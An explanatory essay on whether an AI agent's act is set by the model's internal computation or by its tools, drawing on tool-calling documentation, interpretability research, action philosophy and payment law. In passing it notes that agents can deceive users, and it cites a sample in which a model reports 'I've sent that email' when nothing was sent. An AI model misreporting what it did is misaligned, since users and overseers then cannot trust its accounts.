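# Does an AI model's internal mechanism determine what act it performs, or do its tools?

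## How a model's output becomes an action

A language model is a neural network that, on its own, only takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers now routinely connect models to other software so that certain outputs send an email, edit a file or move money. The combined system is called an AI agent. Either the model's internal mechanism or its tools might determine which act the agent performs. The internal mechanism is the computation that turns an input into a probability for each possible next token. It uses weights, which are numbers set during training, and activations, which are numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. The tools are the software that runs what the model writes, together with the permissions and outside systems that software can use. Philosophers of action, interpretability researchers and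 the engineers who build agents can each explain part of how an agent's act is determined, but no single field studies the question under one name.

Suppose a company uses an agent to settle its invoices, and the model emits the text send_payment(supplier, 500). This is a tool call, a piece of structured output that names a function and its arguments (here a payee and an amount) for other software to run. If the function is connected to a live bank interface, 500 dollars leave the company's account. It might instead be connected to a test account that holds play money, a mock (a stand-in program that only returns the word "success"), or a program that only prints the call on a screen. The model's output is the same string in all four cases, but the supplier receives money only in the first. Whether the model *did* the same thing each time is a separate question, because one event can have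 several true descriptions ("it emitted a call", "it paid the supplier").

### From input to effect

The process starts in the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, reads its output, checks permissions and runs tool calls. The harness combines the user's request and the conversation so far with text descriptions of each tool's name, purpose and arguments. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers, OpenAI's system inserts these descriptions into the system message (the standing instructions in the model's input) in a syntax the model was trained on. At this stage, a tool is only text for the network to process, and its description counts as input tokens.

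The network turns the whole input into activations, layer by layer, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. A separate program, the decoder, then converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which excerpts an article by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives this process its usual name, sampling. The standard formula is

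p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where z(i) is the network's score for token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the "temperature", a number that the developer sets. If we take the input as given, sampling is the first step at which something outside the network makes a difference by design. Imagine that only two tokens are in play: one that opens the payment call, with probability 0.7 at T = 1, and one that opens a question to the user about whether anyone approved the invoice, with probability 0.3. Lower T to 0.5 and the chance of the call rises to about 0.84. Raise T to 2 and it falls to about 0.60. At a temperature of 0 the decoder takes the likelier token every time. The weights and activations behind that choice are identical throughout.

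Developers can also control parts of the call itself. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts the decoder to tokens that fit the tool's declared format, so a booking function that needs a whole number of passengers receives 2 and never "two". OpenAI's interface also lets an application require a call to one named function. If a developer forces a call to send_payment, the application determines that the call will occur, but the network still shapes the arguments. OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. For example, a refund function can take no arguments while ordinary code supplies the order number. A forced call to such a function would carry no information from the network.

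Even before sampling, the same weights and input don't always produce exactly the same computation. Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, traced most of the variation in hosted models' outputs to server load. Load changes how many requests the hardware processes together, which can slightly alter the numbers that the network computes. Other customers' traffic can therefore affect a model's activations, so even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee a repeatable answer. This is an engineering problem more than a challenge to the idea of an internal mechanism.

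The decoder adds each chosen token to the input and repeats its step until the call is complete. The harness then parses the string into a function name and values that a program can use, and may check permissions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose settings permit or block particular tools and require a user's review for riskier general ones. A user can also switch the agent to a mode that skips the permission checks. In the payment example, the company might require a manager's approval for any transfer above 400 dollars, so the model's call would only add the payment to a queue.

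Nothing runs before this point. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's application executes most calls, and Anthropic's servers execute calls to a few built-in tools, such as web search. With the live bank interface, executing the call changes a balance. The harness then adds the returned text to the model's input and runs the network again. This loop continues until an output contains no further call or the loop reaches a limit.

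That returned text may be the model's only evidence of what happened. OpenAI's guide contains sample code for a function called send_email, which prints the recipient and the message, sends nothing, and returns the status "sent". The code has a comment for developers noting that no message goes out, but the returned status doesn't include this information. The guide's sample final reply to the user includes the words "I've sent that email to Bob".

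### What the model reads and what runs

According to Anthropic's guide, the model receives the developer's description of a tool and the result returned by the developer's code, but never the implementation. The tool description is the text in the model's input that lists the available tools and describes what they do. Tool execution is what actually runs when the model makes a call, whether or not it matches the description. The tool context includes both, along with the credentials and systems they reach.

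A tool's description may not match what the tool does. A developer may describe send_payment as a real transfer but connect it to a mock to test an agent, or describe it as a practice exercise but connect it to the live account through a configuration mistake. Smaller mismatches can arise when functions are combined. OpenAI recommends merging functions that an application always calls in sequence, so that a function for looking up a location also marks it on the map. A payment function built on the same advice could file a tax record with every transfer. If the description didn't mention the filing, the call would have an effect that appeared nowhere in the model's input.

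It is almost impossible to tell whether a model's mechanism or its tools determine its act without separating a tool's description from its execution, because "the tools made a difference" could refer to either. If the description is changed from "sends a payment from the company account" to "simulates a payment for staff training", the network's activations can change, and with them the probability of the call. This influence passes through the mechanism, so it shows that the network is sensitive to its input, but not that the act depends on anything beyond the mechanism and that input. If the original description is restored and the live interface is replaced with a mock, the activations behind the call cannot differ as a result, because the network finishes computing the call before execution begins. The replacement changes whether the supplier gets paid, but it cannot show that the mechanism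 responds to its surroundings.

For some common tools, including a command line and a text editor, Anthropic publishes fixed descriptions and has trained its models on thousands of successful runs using these tools. A network trained this way can encode a good deal about what such a tool usually does that isn't in the description, but it still has no access to whatever currently carries out its calls to that tool.

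### The agent loop in symbols

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, set out the loop in a notation that keeps the two sides apart. At each step the agent has a history h, which holds what it has stored from earlier steps, and a new observation x in the form of tokens. It produces an action

a = π(h, x),

where π (the "policy") stands for whatever turns history and observation into a decision. The environment, in state E, then moves to a new state

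E′ = f(E, a),

and yields the next observation. In the payment example, a is the string send_payment(supplier, 500), E includes the company's bank balance, and f covers everything from the permission check onward. The live interface, the test account, the mock and the printing program are four different functions f applied to one and the same a. The state E matters as well: with only 300 dollars in the account, the live interface may decline the very call that it would have carried out a day earlier.

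The policy π covers more than the mechanism because it includes the decoder, and with sampling it gives a probability for each a instead of a single answer. The word "action" can refer to a, in which case π produces the action by definition and the tools only add consequences, or to the payment, in which case π supplies only one part of the action. The equations are compatible with both readings, so the choice of letter is not an argument for either.

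Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, offer a closer view of the tool itself. They treat an agent's action as a bundle of a program function, a text that describes it, and converters between text and program values, and they write

F(α) = R⁻¹(A(R(α))).

Here α is the text of the call, R parses it into values (the supplier, 500), A is the program that runs, and R⁻¹ turns whatever A returns back into text for the model. The equation doesn't include the description, so a developer can replace A without changing the description. But the equation covers only the text that goes in and the text that comes out, so a live bank interface and a mock that both return "success" count as the same function. Jia and colleagues deliberately leave out the wider world because they want to compare how agents organise their context.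 E and f supply this missing part, which is needed to establish what an agent did.

Aghzal and colleagues argue that existing methods for studying the inside of models mostly assume a closed system, in which the explanation of an outcome lies within the network. This assumption fails for agents, because a web agent may perform the same internal computations before and after a website changes its content and still arrive at different outcomes.

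### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say researchers understand a network's decision-making when their knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, say the field looks for the organised causal interactions among parts that produce a behaviour, not just correlations between inputs and outputs.

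A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. One could record activations from a few thousand invoice tasks, label each by whether a payment call followed, and fit the classifier to those labels. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, so a probe may succeed by reading information that the network never uses.

A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and researchers or other models interpret it by examining the texts on which it is most active. One feature might respond to overdue bills. Williams and colleagues point out that people use "feature" both for the internal pattern (the vehicle) and for the thing it represents (the content). The distinction is useful when the pattern is inside a network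 and the thing it represents, such as someone's bank account, is outside it.

Activation patching tests which activations cause a model's output. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as an approved and a rejected invoice, and copy selected activations from one run into the other. If the probability of the payment call changes, those activations helped produce the call. Aghzal and colleagues note that the method needs a fixed baseline for comparison, which is hard to maintain when the agent's input grows after every action.

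A natural language autoencoder translates a model's activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version in which one copy of the model writes an explanation of an activation and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow a close reconstruction. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the explanations can be wrong and sometimes mention details absent from the text the model was processing, so Anthropic's researchers read them for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation.

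All four methods work on activations. None of them takes as input the program that will answer the call.

### How far tools set what a model can do

Stein's study, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a sense of how much depends on the tools. Stein examined 177,436 tools, dating from November 2024 to February 2026, from 19,388 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which programs offer tools to agents. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into tools that read data (perception), analyse it (reasoning) or change something outside the agent (action). Fourteen human validators agreed with this sorting 81% of the time.

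Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000, and the number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 to 1,578. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months, although they make up only 36% of published tools. The download figures count installations rather than calls, cover only 3,854 of the servers, and treat each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. They are decent evidence of what developers equip agents to do, but weaker evidence of what agents have done.

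Stein concludes that tools define an agent's "action space", the set of actions it can take in the world. For example, ChatGPT cannot open a user's Google Drive unless the user enables a tool that gives it access. In Stein's account, how far an agent proceeds without asking a person depends on its configuration, and the complexity of the goals it can pursue depends on the underlying model and its memory. Stein also argues that the model determines the tendency to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action.

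This argument is persuasive for payments, which a model cannot make without a connection to a bank, but less so for acts that people perform with words. Stein writes that agents limited to reasoning tools can deceive users but cannot act themselves. Yet deceiving someone is surely an act, and it requires only the model's output and a reader. Nor does an action space determine which of the available actions an agent takes. With the same send_payment tool, an agent can pay the right supplier, pay the wrong one or make no payment.

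How much a tool determines the act depends on the kind of tool. Any successful call to a function named send_payment sends a payment. A browser tool determines very little, because the same click at the same position may confirm a transfer or close an advertisement, depending on which page is open. With a tool that runs code, the model's output specifies much of the procedure. General-purpose tools such as these grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data. Stein accepts that counting tools cannot reveal which actions agents carry out with general-purpose ones. To find that out, an investigator would need the text of the call and the state of the system that received it.

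## One act under several descriptions

Philosophers of action have long disagreed about how many things a person does when one movement has a string of effects. Many of them start from an example in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man moves his arm up and down on a pump handle. By doing this he works the pump, fills the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water, and poisons the people who live there, because someone has contaminated the source. Anscombe holds that he performs only one action, though it has several true descriptions. In these circumstances, moving his arm is working the pump, working the pump is filling the cistern, and filling the cistern is poisoning the household.

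What someone does depends heavily on the circumstances. If the source were clean, or if the pipe ran to a garden pond, the same arm movement would poison nobody. Likewise, the text send_payment(supplier, 500) pays the supplier only if it reaches a live bank interface. Anscombe contrasts a burning stove with a man paying his gas bill, and remarks on how enormously complex the man's "doing" appears to be.

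Anscombe's descriptions also have an order. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that people asked why they are doing something often answer with a further description of the same action. The man moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is refilling the house's water supply. These answers may leave out some true descriptions. A man who knows about the poison but says he was only doing his job still poisons the household, though Anscombe does not think his answer makes the poisoning intentional.

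### One event or many acts

Donald Davidson agreed with Anscombe, and his essay "Agency" (1971), reprinted in Davidson (2001), *Essays on Actions and Events*, is the best-known defence of their view. He considers a queen who kills a king by moving her hand so that poison pours into his ear. The king dies some time after her hand moves, so it is less obvious when the killing happens. Davidson argues that killing someone is doing something that causes their death. The queen did that when she moved her hand, so the killing is the hand movement, described in terms of one of its effects.

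Davidson rejects two other accounts of how the queen's hand movement relates to the killing. The first is that the movement caused the killing. The queen would then have caused herself to kill the king, and we could ask how she did that. The only plausible answer is that she moved her hand, which was already enough to kill him. The second is that the killing is a longer event that begins with the hand movement and ends with the death. The queen would then still have something to complete after her hand stops. Davidson thinks this is absurd, because she has finished even though the poison hasn't yet taken effect. He concludes, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." Here "move" also covers standing still. In a 1979 note he concedes that the sentence is misleading out of context, since moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body.

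Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) counts acts differently, defining an act as a person's having a certain property at a certain time. Two acts are identical only if the person, the property and the time are all the same. Moving one's arm and poisoning a household are different properties, so the man at the pump performs at least four acts. Goldman says each act "generates" the next. Some acts generate others by causing something, and others through a rule, as when a driver signals a turn by extending an arm.

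Both views have to account for the word "by". The man poisons the household by working the pump, but he doesn't work the pump by poisoning the household. Goldman took this as evidence that the acts differ, because if the poisoning were the pumping, "by" should work in both directions. He made a similar argument about causation. If the pump handle squeaks, the man's pumping caused the squeak, but it sounds false to say that his poisoning of the household caused it.

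Davidson has an answer to the first argument. He treats "The queen killed the king by pouring poison in his ear" as equivalent to "The queen poured poison in the king's ear, thus causing his death". "By" works in only one direction because causation does, and this doesn't require two acts. The argument about the squeak is harder for him, because he must accept that the poisoning caused the squeak. That sounds odd mainly because "the poisoning" describes the cause by an effect unrelated to the squeak. "The thing he did that poisoned them also made the handle squeak" sounds ordinary.

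In a 1985 essay, Davidson discusses another objection, raised by Terence Parsons. Suppose someone alerts a burglar by turning on a light. If a single event is both a turning-on and an alerting, and involves both the light and the burglar, it seems to follow that the person turned on the burglar. Davidson replies that the person performed one action, turning on the light, and that this caused a further event, the burglar becoming alert. The same reply covers a tool call with several effects. If a send_payment call pays a supplier and also files a tax record, it doesn't follow that the agent filed the supplier.

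Arthur Danto used the term "basic acts" for acts, such as moving a hand, that people don't do by doing something else. Danto thought basic acts cause other acts, such as moving a stone. Davidson thinks this confuses an act with its effect. When I close a door by moving my hand, the movement causes the door to close, but it doesn't cause *my closing the door*, because my closing the door is the same act as my moving my hand.

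Joel Feinberg observed that we can describe an action narrowly or stretch the description to include its effects, which he called the accordion effect. We can say that Jones turned a key, opened a door, startled Smith or killed Smith, all on the basis of the same bodily movements. In a passage that Friggieri quotes, J. L. Austin similarly considered it a commonplace that we can count a long stretch of an act's consequences as part of the act. Davidson accepts the accordion effect but thinks that only the description stretches, because an event that lasted longer each time we mentioned another effect could not be the same event.

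### The time of a killing

Delayed effects are a problem for both ways of counting acts. Judith Jarvis Thomson examined the problem in "The Time of a Killing" (1971). Suppose one man shoots another at noon and the victim dies at midnight. If the shooting is the killing, the killing was over at noon, so the man seems to have killed his victim twelve hours before the victim died. Thomson took this as a reason to deny that the shooting is the killing. Davidson had published a version of the puzzle in 1969, in which someone poisons a spaceship's water tank while it is on Earth and the traveller takes a fatal drink on Mars.

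Davidson accepts that the killing was over at noon and tries to make this less strange. The shooting doesn't change at midnight, but from then on we can describe it as a killing. Similarly, a man becomes a grandfather when his grandchild is born, even if he has already died. In 1985 Davidson revised part of his answer, using the example of Arthur, who hides a time bomb on an aeroplane. "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane" reports two events, something Arthur did and the destruction it caused. A full answer to "When did Arthur destroy the aeroplane?" therefore gives two times, but Arthur's *action* occurred when he planted the bomb.

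Goldman can deny that the killing happened at noon, when the shooting did, but he still has to say when it happened. If it lasts until midnight, the killer might be asleep or dead while still performing it, and if it occurs only at midnight, he may be doing nothing when he performs it. Neither answer is much more plausible than Davidson's, so the puzzle alone doesn't settle how to count acts.

The same puzzle could arise with a payment agent. Suppose the agent makes the payment call on Friday evening, and the payment waits in a queue for a manager's approval. An engineer shuts the agent down on Saturday, the manager approves the payment on Monday, and the money arrives on Tuesday. Davidson's account dates the agent's action to Friday. On Tuesday, when the agent is no longer running, it becomes true that this action caused a payment, so an auditor would want both dates.

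Because the manager approved the payment, it is unclear whether the agent paid the supplier or only requested a payment that the manager then made. Davidson discusses a similar case, in which Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally. Jones certainly didn't shoot Clifford, but Davidson leaves open whether we should say that Jones killed him.

The same puzzle arises about where an act takes place, and Davidson discusses a court case that raised it. Two men, Thomas and Humphries, fought on an Irish ship about fifteen miles off the Welsh coast, and Humphries went overboard and died. An Irish court convicted Thomas of manslaughter. On appeal, his lawyer argued that the court had no jurisdiction because the death had not happened on the ship. The appeal failed, and Davidson agrees with the outcome but not the court's reasoning. He thinks the crime took place entirely on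 board because the unlawful act did not include the death it caused. By the same reasoning, an agent's act would take place where its model runs, even if the bank is in another country.

### The payment under each view

The table below lists seven descriptions of what the agent did and shows which of them are true for each program that might receive the call.

| Act description | Live bank interface | Test account | Mock | Printing program |
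|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the probability of a token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emitted the text send_payment(supplier, 500) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Called the payment function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed an account balance | Yes | Yes (play money) | No | No |
| Printed the payment details | No | No | No | Yes |
| Paid the supplier | Yes | No | No | No |
| Left the company unable to pay its rent | Only if the balance was low | No | No | No |

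The description "raised the probability of a token" depends only on the model's mechanism and input. "Emitted the text" also depends on the decoder picking the right tokens, and "called the payment function" depends on a harness that parses the text and passes it on. The remaining descriptions depend on the program that receives the call, and the one about the rent also depends on how much money the company had.

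On Davidson's view, each column describes one event, and every "yes" marks a true description of it. The mechanism and the decoder together may produce the event without determining every true description of it. The event with the live interface was a payment and the event with the mock was not, although the two looked the same from inside the model.

On Goldman's view, every "yes" is a separate act. If the company's balance was healthy, the agent performs five of the listed acts with the live interface, four with the test account, three with the mock and four with the printing program. Replacing the live interface with the mock therefore changes which acts exist. The agent still emits the text, but it no longer changes a balance or pays the supplier.

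The question of whether a model's mechanism or its tools determine its act therefore means something different on each view. For Davidson, it could be asking which event occurred, which the mechanism and decoder largely settle, or what kind of act that event was, which often depends on its effects. For Goldman, the agent performs several distinct acts. The mechanism and decoder are enough for some of them, such as emitting the text, but others, such as paying the supplier, also require the right tools.

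Neither view gives a simple answer to whether the agent does "the same thing" in all four cases. The four runs are four separate events on any view, just as four people pumping water at four houses perform four separate actions. But Davidson points out that "the same thing" often just means something similar. If Jones buys his wife a leopard and Smith "does the same thing", Smith may have bought his own wife a different leopard, or bought one for Jones's wife, so we need to know which similarity the speaker has in mind. The four runs are alike in the text they produce and differ in whether the supplier gets any money.

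Davidson and Goldman could fill in the table identically, so for most practical purposes it matters little which of them is right. It would matter for a rule that counted acts. If a company allowed its agent "one action" before a person had to check its work, then by Goldman's count the agent would use up its allowance before it had finished a single payment.

### What a language model's basic act would be

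An agent can pay a supplier by calling a function, and call the function by emitting text. Its basic act would be the one it doesn't perform by doing something else. That act could be producing a probability distribution, emitting a single token or emitting a whole call, or the model may have no basic act at all.

The distribution is an odd thing to count as an act, though it is a natural candidate if "the agent" means the network alone, because it comes from the network's scores before the decoder picks a token. If the network gives a payment call a probability of 0.7 and a question to the user 0.3, it hasn't performed seven tenths of one act and three tenths of the other. A distribution seems closer to what happens in a person's brain before a movement. Davidson considers whether such brain events might be more basic than pointing a finger. He grants that a person may make these events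 happen, but replies that doing something that causes one's finger to move just is moving one's finger, so the brain events don't add an earlier act.

A single token is a definite output and can affect the model's next step, but most tokens in a tool call do nothing outside the model until the call is complete. Austin criticised a similar reduction of human action in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956). He thought the claim that doing something comes down to moving parts of the body was about as true as the claim that saying something comes down to moving the tongue.

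Tokens also raise the question of whether the decoder is part of the agent. Davidson distinguishes three situations in which I can correctly say that I spilled the coffee. I may spill it intentionally. I may tip out my cup believing that it contains tea, and then spilling the coffee is still my action, though not an intentional one. Or you may jiggle my hand, and then it isn't my action. At a high temperature, the decoder will sometimes pick a token to which the network had assigned a very low probability. This is like the jiggled hand if the agent is only the network, but not if the agent includes the decoder, because then nothing outside the agent interfered.

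A whole call is a better candidate for a basic act, partly because a harness can't run half of one. It also resembles Davidson's example of tying shoelaces. Most people can only say that their fingers move in whatever way ties the laces, and Davidson accepts this as an adequate description of a basic act. The tokens of a call likewise have little in common except that the call needs them. Producing them takes many runs of the network, with a sampling step after each, but Davidson allows an event to have gaps between its parts, as a chess tournament does. For an agent that includes a decoder and a harness, the whole call is probably the best choice.

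There may still be no basic act, because Davidson counts an event as someone's action only if the person does it intentionally under at least one description. In his example, a naval officer presses a button to summon a steward with tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the ship was the officer's action because he pressed the button intentionally. It would not have been his action if a wave had thrown him against the button. A model that calls a live payment function because its description says "practice exercise" is like the officer who wanted tea, provided that the model has intentions. If it has none, it is more like the officer thrown by the wave. *Intention, belief and trying* in models are a separate matter, but some philosophers deny, without relying on Davidson's test, that model outputs are actions.

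### Whether model outputs are actions at all

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that a system's output is not automatically an action and that language models are not autonomous agents. It draws on theories that explain minds through living bodies and their activity, and it sets three conditions for agency. An agent must produce or sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Its goals or norms must come from that process. It must also be the source of its interaction with its surroundings and regulate that interaction by its own norms.

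A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its membrane, sugar is good for it because sugar keeps the metabolism running, and the bacterium itself changes how it moves. By contrast, when a nurse looks after a hospital patient, the care serves the patient's goals, but it is the nurse's action because the nurse is its source.

Barandiaran and Almendros think language models clearly fail the first two conditions. People build and maintain the models, and it's hard even to say whether the agent would be the input, the network's operations or the hardware. Models also have nothing at stake in their outputs, and the error measure that shapes them in training comes from outside. They can often find mistakes in their earlier output when asked, but Barandiaran and Almendros take the need to be asked as a sign that models have no norms of their own. The third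 condition is less clear-cut. A model only responds to its input, but its own output becomes part of that input, and agent software can make it more of a source of what happens next. In this account, tools define both the "bodies" and the environments of agents based on language models.

Barandiaran and Almendros say that machines carry out *operations* rather than actions. An operation is a sequence of occurrences that someone can interpret as serving some end state. It is defined by outsiders, whereas an agent defines its own action. Barandiaran and Almendros use *task* for something that a person can do as an action and a machine can do as an operation, such as paying an invoice.

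They also describe two positions that would count language models as agents. Representational computationalists identify thinking with drawing inferences from internal representations of the world. On this view, if you read that it will rain and take an umbrella, the important part is the inference, which a model can also make. It can't carry the umbrella, but it can tell you to take one or signal a car's sunroof to close. The philosopher Luciano Floridi instead describes such systems as having "agency without intelligence". As Barandiaran and Almendros summarise his account, an agent only needs to be able to perform certain actions and be autonomous enough to do so without outside control.

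Barandiaran and Almendros find Floridi's account too liberal. They argue that actions involve intention and purpose, and they contrast reaching for a bike with being pushed towards it by the wind. This is a weak objection to Floridi, because he requires autonomy, which already rules out someone pushed by the wind. A better argument for their side is that a model's goals come from its developers and users. But this also seems to rule out too much, since an accountant who pays a bill on a manager's instructions is acting, although the goal is the manager's. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the accountant has a life and an identity to maintain, and follows instructions partly for that reason. The disagreement is then about whether action requires having something at stake, which facts about tool calls can't settle.

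Action may also come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes at least four levels: involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity such as a spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents. A model might act at the spider's level without acting at the higher ones. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably resist this, because even a bacterium can be autonomous in their sense. *Agents and Their Actions* describes a different view, on which genuine agency is always intentional and inanimate things perform only "ersatz" actions. This view would also deny bacteria genuine agency, unless they have intentions.

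Even if model outputs are not actions, most of the original question remains, because the table still shows which descriptions are true of the model's output and what makes them true. Davidson notes that his puzzles about time and place also arise for events that nobody performs. For example, when the sun melts the snow, the sun does something at one time and place, and the snow melts at another. If Barandiaran and Almendros are right about operations, the mechanism may determine even less than it does on Davidson's view, because whether something counts as a payment operation depends partly on how people interpret it.

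The larger change is in who made the payment. According to Davidson, the accordion effect works only for agents. If Jones swings a bat, and the bat hits a ball that breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did. We also say that the ball broke it, but we mean only that the ball's motion caused the breakage. If a language model isn't an agent, "the model paid the supplier" can likewise mean only that its output caused a payment. But the employee who switched the system on did so intentionally, and this led to the payment, so on Davidson's account the employee paid the supplier, perhaps without knowing it. If the model is an agent, it is much less clear that the employee paid anyone, because the model stands between the employee and the payment much as Smith stands between Jones and Clifford's death.

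## Payments and attacks as acts that depend on rules and permission

Whether an act counts as paying a supplier or attacking a server depends on rules and permission as well as physical effects. A live bank interface can process a send_payment call without error and still leave the company owing its supplier 500 dollars, because legal rules determine when a bank transfer counts as payment. Similarly, a command that copies files from a server may be part of a security test the server's owner ordered, or it may be a crime.

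### What people do by speaking

J. L. Austin gave the classic account of acts that depend on rules in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He distinguished the act of saying something with a certain meaning (the locutionary act), the act performed *in* saying it (the illocutionary act) and the act of bringing something about *by* saying it (the perlocutionary act). If a man says "Shoot her!" to someone with a gun, his locutionary act is saying those words with their English meaning. In saying them he may also order the listener to shoot, which is an illocutionary act, and he has then given the order even if the listener ignores it. If the listener obeys, the man has also performed the perlocutionary act of getting the listener to shoot her.

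We can divide a tool call in much the same way. The agent produces the text `send_payment(supplier, 500)`. Producing that text may count as instructing a bank to pay, and it may result in the supplier receiving the money.

Austin also set out conditions for acts such as naming a ship or making a bet to succeed. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, the people and circumstances must be right for it, and everyone involved must carry it out correctly and completely. If any of these conditions fails, the act misfires, meaning that it doesn't happen. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a hull and shouts a name hasn't named the ship, and "I bet you sixpence" isn't a bet until somebody takes it up. Austin added that some procedures are meant for people who have particular thoughts or intentions and who will behave accordingly. Someone who doesn't meet these conditions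 abuses the procedure but still performs the act. For example, a person who promises without intending to keep the promise has still promised.

Whether an act is void depends mostly on the speaker's surroundings, while the speaker's state of mind affects whether it is sincere. Two people with identical thoughts could therefore smash identical bottles, and only one of them would name a ship. Austin set aside words spoken on stage, which he thought were hollow in a peculiar way. An actor who bets sixpence in a play owes nothing. A model's call to a mock tool is a bit like the actor's bet, except that the actor knows the bet isn't real.

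John Searle developed Austin's ideas in *Speech Acts* (1969) and *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He observed that some rules, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, regulate behaviour that would exist anyway, while others make a kind of behaviour possible. Without the rules of chess, people could push pieces of wood around a board, but nobody could checkmate anyone. Searle called rules of this second kind constitutive and gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, pieces of paper printed by a particular government agency (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C).

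The result of one rule can be the starting point for another. Sounds can count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, and the promise as part of a contract. In the payment example, a call sent with the company's credentials may count as an instruction to its bank. Once the right bank accepts it, the instruction counts as a payment, and the payment counts as settling the invoice. Software determines whether the call reaches the bank, but the later steps depend on rules that, in Searle's view, hold because people collectively accept them.

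### When an instruction becomes a payment

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have enacted in similar forms, sets out these steps for bank transfers. The New York State Senate's *Payment Order* defines a payment order as an instruction to a bank to pay someone a fixed or determinable amount of money, or to have another bank do so. The official comment on acceptance, which the D.C. Council (1992) publishes with its version of the code, describes a payment order as a request that the bank can reject unless it has agreed to accept such orders or a transfer system's rules require it to.

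Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4A-406*, the payer pays when the recipient's bank accepts an order for the recipient's benefit. Suppose the company has an account at Bank A and the supplier has one at Bank B. The agent's call leads the harness to instruct Bank A, which then instructs Bank B. According to another official comment, also from the D.C. Council (1992), a case like this involves two payment orders but only one payment from the company to the supplier, which happens when Bank B accepts. At that point the company normally no longer owes the supplier anything. Until Bank B accepts, the agent hasn't paid the supplier, even if the interface is live.

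Under the New York State Senate's *Acceptance of Payment Order*, Bank B accepts the order at the earliest of several events. The bank may pay the supplier, notify the supplier, or receive the full amount from the sender. It can also accept by doing nothing, so a payment can take place just because time has passed. If the sender's account at that bank covers the order, acceptance happens when the bank opens on the business day after the payment date, unless the bank rejects the order in time.

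The comment on acceptance describes a bank that receives an order to pay account 12345 and mistakenly credits account 12346. The mistaken credit isn't an acceptance, but the bank will normally accept the order anyway once it receives the money from the sender, and it then owes that amount to the holder of account 12345. Under the rule about when a payer pays, the payer has then paid the right person, even though the money is in a stranger's account.

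Even the identity of the payer can depend on later events. In another of the comment's examples, a customer tells Bank A on 1 April to pay someone on 15 April, but Bank A mistakenly sends the money at once, and the recipient's bank releases it the same day. On 3 April the customer concludes that there was no debt and cancels the order, which is still possible because Bank A's early transfer didn't count as accepting it. Bank A has therefore paid the recipient by mistake and has to try to get the money back. If the customer hadn't cancelled, the same transfer would ordinarily have served as the customer's own payment. If an AI agent had sent the original instruction, nobody could have determined who the payer was by examining the agent's network on 1 April.

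The wording of an instruction also affects whether it counts as a payment order. An order to pay "when the shipping documents arrive" falls outside Article 4A, because a payment order can't set any condition except the time of payment. A model that added such a condition to its tool call could change the legal category of the instruction it sent. Article 4A also excludes card payments, cheques and transfers that the recipient initiates, so other rules determine when those payments occur.

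### The same request with different keys

*Create a payout*, a documentation page from the payment processor Stripe, describes a request that moves money from a business's Stripe balance to its bank account. The sample request contains an amount (1100 cents), a currency and an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the Stripe account to use. If the key is a test key rather than a live one, Stripe sends no money, "though every other action occurs as if you're in live mode".

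In this example, the business is moving its own money, not paying a supplier. The request needn't name a bank account, because Stripe will use the default one. Stripe keeps test and live data apart, so a request that named an account would need a different identifier in each mode. If the request names no account, the key can be the only difference between the test request and the live one. If the harness adds the key after the model has written the call, the model's text is identical in both modes.

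According to Stripe's *API keys*, secret test keys start with "sk_test_" and secret live keys with "sk_live_", so a model that could read the key could tell which mode it was in. If the harness hides the key, the model may not find out until after it has made the call, from the "livemode" field in Stripe's response. The response also gives the payout's initial status as "pending", so even a live response doesn't confirm that the money has arrived.

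Stripe also lets a business tag a key as belonging to an AI agent. A designated person must then approve sensitive actions, which by default include payouts, before they take effect. With a tagged key, the same request counts only as a request for a payout, which that person may refuse. In Searle's terms, the request is X, the key helps to set the context C, and Y may be a simulated payout, a real one or a request for one.

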